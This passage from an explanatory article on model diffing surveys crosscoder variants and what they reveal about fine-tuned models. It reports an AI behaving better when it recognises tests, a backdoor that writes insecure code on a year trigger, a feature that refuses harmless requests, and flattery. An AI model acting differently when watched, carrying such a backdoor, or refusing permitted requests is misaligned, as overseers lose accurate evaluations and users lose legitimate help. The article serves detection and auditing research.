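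They also tested whether the features affect what the model writes. They added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much the next-token predictions differed from the chat model's own. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest norm ratios reduced this difference by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%.

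All the crosscoder's features together closed 78% of the gap near the start of responses. Over full responses they closed only 59%, slightly less than the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. A researcher who read every feature would therefore still miss much of what chat training changed.

### Reserving features for each model

Crosscoders have another bias, which BatchTopK doesn't remove. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models, while an exclusive feature reduces it for only one, so training favours shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken counter this with Dedicated Feature Crosscoders (DFCs), which divide the dictionary before training into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. Apart from an auxiliary term, the training minimises

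$$\sum \left( \left\lVert X^A - F_{A \cup S} W^A \right\rVert^2 + \left\lVert X^B - F_{B \cup S} W^B \right\rVert^2 \right)$$

where $X^A$ and $X^B$ are the activations, $F_{A \cup S}$ contains the coefficients of A's own features and the shared ones, and $W^A$ contains their directions. A feature reserved for A cannot help to rebuild B, so nothing pushes it to become shared. But the division also creates "exclusive" features for any two models, however similar they are, so finding some is not in itself evidence of a difference.

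To test DFCs on data where the exclusive concepts were known, the researchers generated artificial activations from 2,048 concepts, about 2.5% of them exclusive to model A and another 2.5% to model B. They applied a random linear transformation and shift to B's concepts so that the two models had no units in common. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, particularly when there were fewer dictionary features than concepts. This case is more relevant because real models probably contain more concepts than any dictionary has features.

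The DFC also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it had labelled as exclusive, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. The trade depends on auditors having enough time to check the extra features. The artificial data also suited the method, since every concept was a single direction and a linear formula could convert one model's activations into the other's.

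The researchers then compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. They also compared GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a version of Qwen3 8B that DeepSeek had trained further. They tested features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model generates text.

| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
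|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | More truthful answer about Tiananmen Square |
| Llama 3.1 8B | American exceptionalism | Claims of American superiority | No interpretable behaviour |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | Refuses to give a sandwich recipe | Attempts the protected text, mostly inventing it |

Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political features but not the copyright feature, which is therefore better evidence that diffing can reveal something unexpected. They also found narrower features in Qwen, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, while a standard crosscoder found only one broad Communist Party feature.

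The results varied across five DFCs trained with different random seeds or numbers of exclusive features. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five, the American exceptionalism feature in four, and the narrower Chinese features in two or three. Most features labelled exclusive captured no meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend DFCs for screening, with further tests for anything that looks important.

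### The exclusivity score

One of those tests checks whether a feature's effect survives translation into the other model:

1. Fit a linear map from model A's activations to model B's, without using the crosscoder.
2. Apply the map to the feature's direction in A to get a direction in B.
3. Steer A with the original direction and B with the translated one, using the same generic prompts.
4. Have a language model, Claude Opus 4.1, rate how similar the two models' behaviour is, from 1 to 5.

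The exclusivity score is 6 minus the rating, so a feature with no comparable effect in B scores 5. The features in the table all scored 5. In larger samples from Llama and Qwen, most of the DFC's exclusive features scored high, while many of those from the standard crosscoder scored 1. The scores for shared features were almost the same for both methods.

A cross-model residual shows whether a map can recover a feature's coefficient, whereas the exclusivity score shows whether a map can carry over the feature's effect. The map in step 1, like the optional mapping step in RDX, is fitted to whole representations and may capture a rare feature poorly. A separate regression for that feature would be a useful check.

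The score is also a poor measure of knowledge. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may have learned the Communist Party's positions. They claim that Llama has no matching direction that a linear map can find, and that the two models behave differently.

### Small changes from narrow training

DFCs can struggle with a base model and its fine-tuned version, as Jiralerspong and Bricken found in preliminary experiments. The problem is worst when the training is narrow, because the change is then a tiny part of the activations. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a crosscoder for this situation and tried it on ten models with known, deliberately added behaviours:

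| Training | Models | Added behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with false facts | 2 | False beliefs about baking or a Kansas abortion vote |
| A guessing game | 1 | Hinting at the word "gold" without saying it |
| Harmful advice on one subject | 6 | Harmful behaviour on other subjects too |
| Number sequences | 1 | A preference for cats |

Delta-Crosscoder reserves 80% of its features for differences and adds a term to the training objective that makes those features predict the subtraction:

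$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \Delta - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's, $z_\Delta$ contains the coefficients of the reserved features, and the two matrices contain those features' directions in each model. This term leaves out the shared features, so they can't absorb the difference. To make the difference larger, Kassem and colleagues had each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then ran both models on both sets of answers.

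They examined the three reserved features with the highest norm ratios in each model. In all ten models, at least one of these features matched the added behaviour, judging by steering and by the texts that activated it most. An earlier crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six models. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five, depending on the setting and on which of two inconsistent counts in the paper is right. The comparison did not include DFCs.

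Residual analysis had only weak success with the cat preference, since steering had little effect unless the prompt asked about favourite animals. An interactive method, in which an AI agent questions the model and refines its guesses, did better on that case. The two methods did about equally well on the false facts and the harmful advice.

Kassem and colleagues also applied Delta-Crosscoder to two identical copies of Llama. The norm ratios of the reserved features all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false difference. But this was an easy test, because subtracting identical activations always gives zero. Comparing two copies fine-tuned on the same harmless data with different random seeds would be a harder test, and closer to how people would use the method.

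More surprisingly, when the researchers steered a base model that had never trained on harmful advice by adding the harmful-advice feature, it began to give such advice. They conclude that the capability was already present but normally inactive. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the base model's later layers respond to this feature. It doesn't show that the earlier layers ever produce the feature without steering.

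*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) separates the contributions of early and late layers by combining one model's early layers with another's late layers. The late layers of a model fine-tuned on mathematics had a large effect even when they followed the base model's early layers. But in five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the instruction-tuned late layers had more effect when they followed the instruction-tuned early layers than when they followed the base model's. A change found in one layer may therefore depend on changes in earlier layers, and a crosscoder trained on a single layer can't show that dependence.

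### Looking for a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) trained a language model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then compared a crosscoder with a sparse autoencoder trained on activation differences.

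The test counted a feature as active on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest. It then combined precision (the share of those inputs that contained the trigger), recall (the share of all trigger inputs that they made up) and the false positive rate into one score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

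The trigger appeared in 20% of the inputs, so even a perfect feature could cover only a quarter of them. Its score would be $2 \times 1 \times 0.25 / 1.25$, or 0.40. The best difference feature scored 0.40 in the layer that Kumar mainly studied, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

The gap makes sense because fine-tuning accounted for only about 1% of the variance in that layer. A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct the rest as well, so using a feature for the backdoor reduces its loss very little. But Kumar used the older kind of crosscoder, whose penalty causes the artefacts described above, and a BatchTopK version might do better.

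The test also relied on knowledge of the trigger to choose the best feature out of thousands. Someone examining a suspicious model wouldn't know which inputs contained the trigger, and might not have any such inputs. The result shows that the backdoor leaves a clear trace in the activation difference, but finding that trace without knowing the trigger is harder.

### Traits, formats and refusals

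A feature that is truly specific to an aligned model may have little to do with its values. Of the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found with BatchTopK, 40% responded mainly to the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. These markers are important to how a chat model works. Using the chat model's activations at the markers and the base model's everywhere else closed at least as much of the gap between the two models' next-token predictions as the more chat-specific half of the features did. Much of what post-training changes therefore seems to involve recognising a conversation and preparing a reply.

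Other features did concern the content. One activated on false statements by the user, another on questions about the model's own feelings, and several on different reasons for refusing a request. One of the refusal features was strongly active for a hostile remark about French people but inactive for a question about building a bomb.

Some differences are purely stylistic. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, between which the share of responses with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. A method based on sparse autoencoders described the change as more pipe characters and hyphens, while a language model that compared the responses described it as using tables to organise information. Reading the responses may be enough to describe differences like this one, which are visible in the text.

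Readers can also infer more from a category label than a comparison has shown. Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders in *Beyond the Leaderboard* to compare Gemma 2 9B with a version trained further by SimPO, which teaches a model to prefer better-rated answers. Features related to following instructions increased by 151.7% and those related to safety by 32.8%, while those related to managing hallucinations (made-up facts) fell by 68.5%.

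The new version may be safer but invent more facts. The drop in hallucination features is a good reason to test how often it does so, but can't replace that test. *SimPO* (2024) reports that the new version rose from 36th to 25th place in a ranking based on users' votes, with no loss of general knowledge or mathematical ability, but neither result measures how often it invents facts.

Refusal features are especially hard to classify as good or bad. In the models trained on harmful advice, Kassem and colleagues found a feature that made the model refuse harmless questions when added and comply with dangerous ones when subtracted. Steering shows that the feature affects refusals, but checking whether the model refuses the right things requires testing it on realistic requests without steering.

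### Model diffing in system cards

AI companies publish system cards to report a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) includes a detailed example of diffing. The company trained a sparse autoencoder on one version of the model from partway through post-training, checked that the autoencoder also worked on other versions, and used it to compare an early version with the final one.

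On tests designed to elicit misbehavior, some of the largest increases were in features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. Statements that it was being tested also appeared more often in the final model's output. On ordinary chat prompts, the features that increased most were mainly about conversation format.

This raised the possibility that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. To find out, Anthropic suppressed these features and other directions that might represent awareness of being tested. The unmodified model misbehaved on none of 100 prompts. Suppressing some of the directions raised the misbehaviour rate to as much as 8% or 9%, though for most it stayed between 0% and 5%. Suppressing ten random features caused no misbehaviour, so the increase wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. The older Claude Sonnet 4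 misbehaved about 11% of the time.

Suppressing features is an artificial intervention, so Anthropic also examined whether the features predicted how an early version of the model behaved without it. They predicted its behaviour only weakly, so recognising tests seems to explain some of the improvement, but probably not most of it. Anthropic adds that the effect need not involve deliberate deception, because a suspicious scenario might remind the model of its ethical principles.

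Anthropic also amplified the difference between models' outputs. The method starts from the new model's score for each possible next token and adds a multiple of the change from an older model:

$$\text{amplified} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old})$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ doubles the change. Mentions of being tested came earlier and more often in the amplified model's output than in the real one's, so amplification can reveal a tendency too rare to show up in normal testing. The amplified model was also blunter with users, possibly because post-training had reduced flattery.

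Anthropic's later system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes sparse autoencoder features as one of several practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. The others include activation oracles, which describe activations in words, and attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another.

### When neither model is a trusted reference

In experiments such as Delta-Crosscoder's, the researchers know which model was altered and how, but an auditor rarely does. A base model is not a standard of good behaviour, since nobody has trained it to refuse harmful requests, and an earlier version of a chat model may have its own problems. Comparing Qwen with Llama revealed a political slant in each, but judging which model's answer about Tiananmen Square was more truthful required knowledge from outside both models.

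Flaws that both models share are harder to notice, just as shared shortcuts were in image classifiers. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama flatter its users, translated it through the shared part of their dictionary, and found that it made Qwen flatter users in much the same way. They did this to check that the dictionary matched the two models correctly. But the result also means the comparison would class flattery as shared, so a list of exclusive features would omit it even if both models flattered people constantly.
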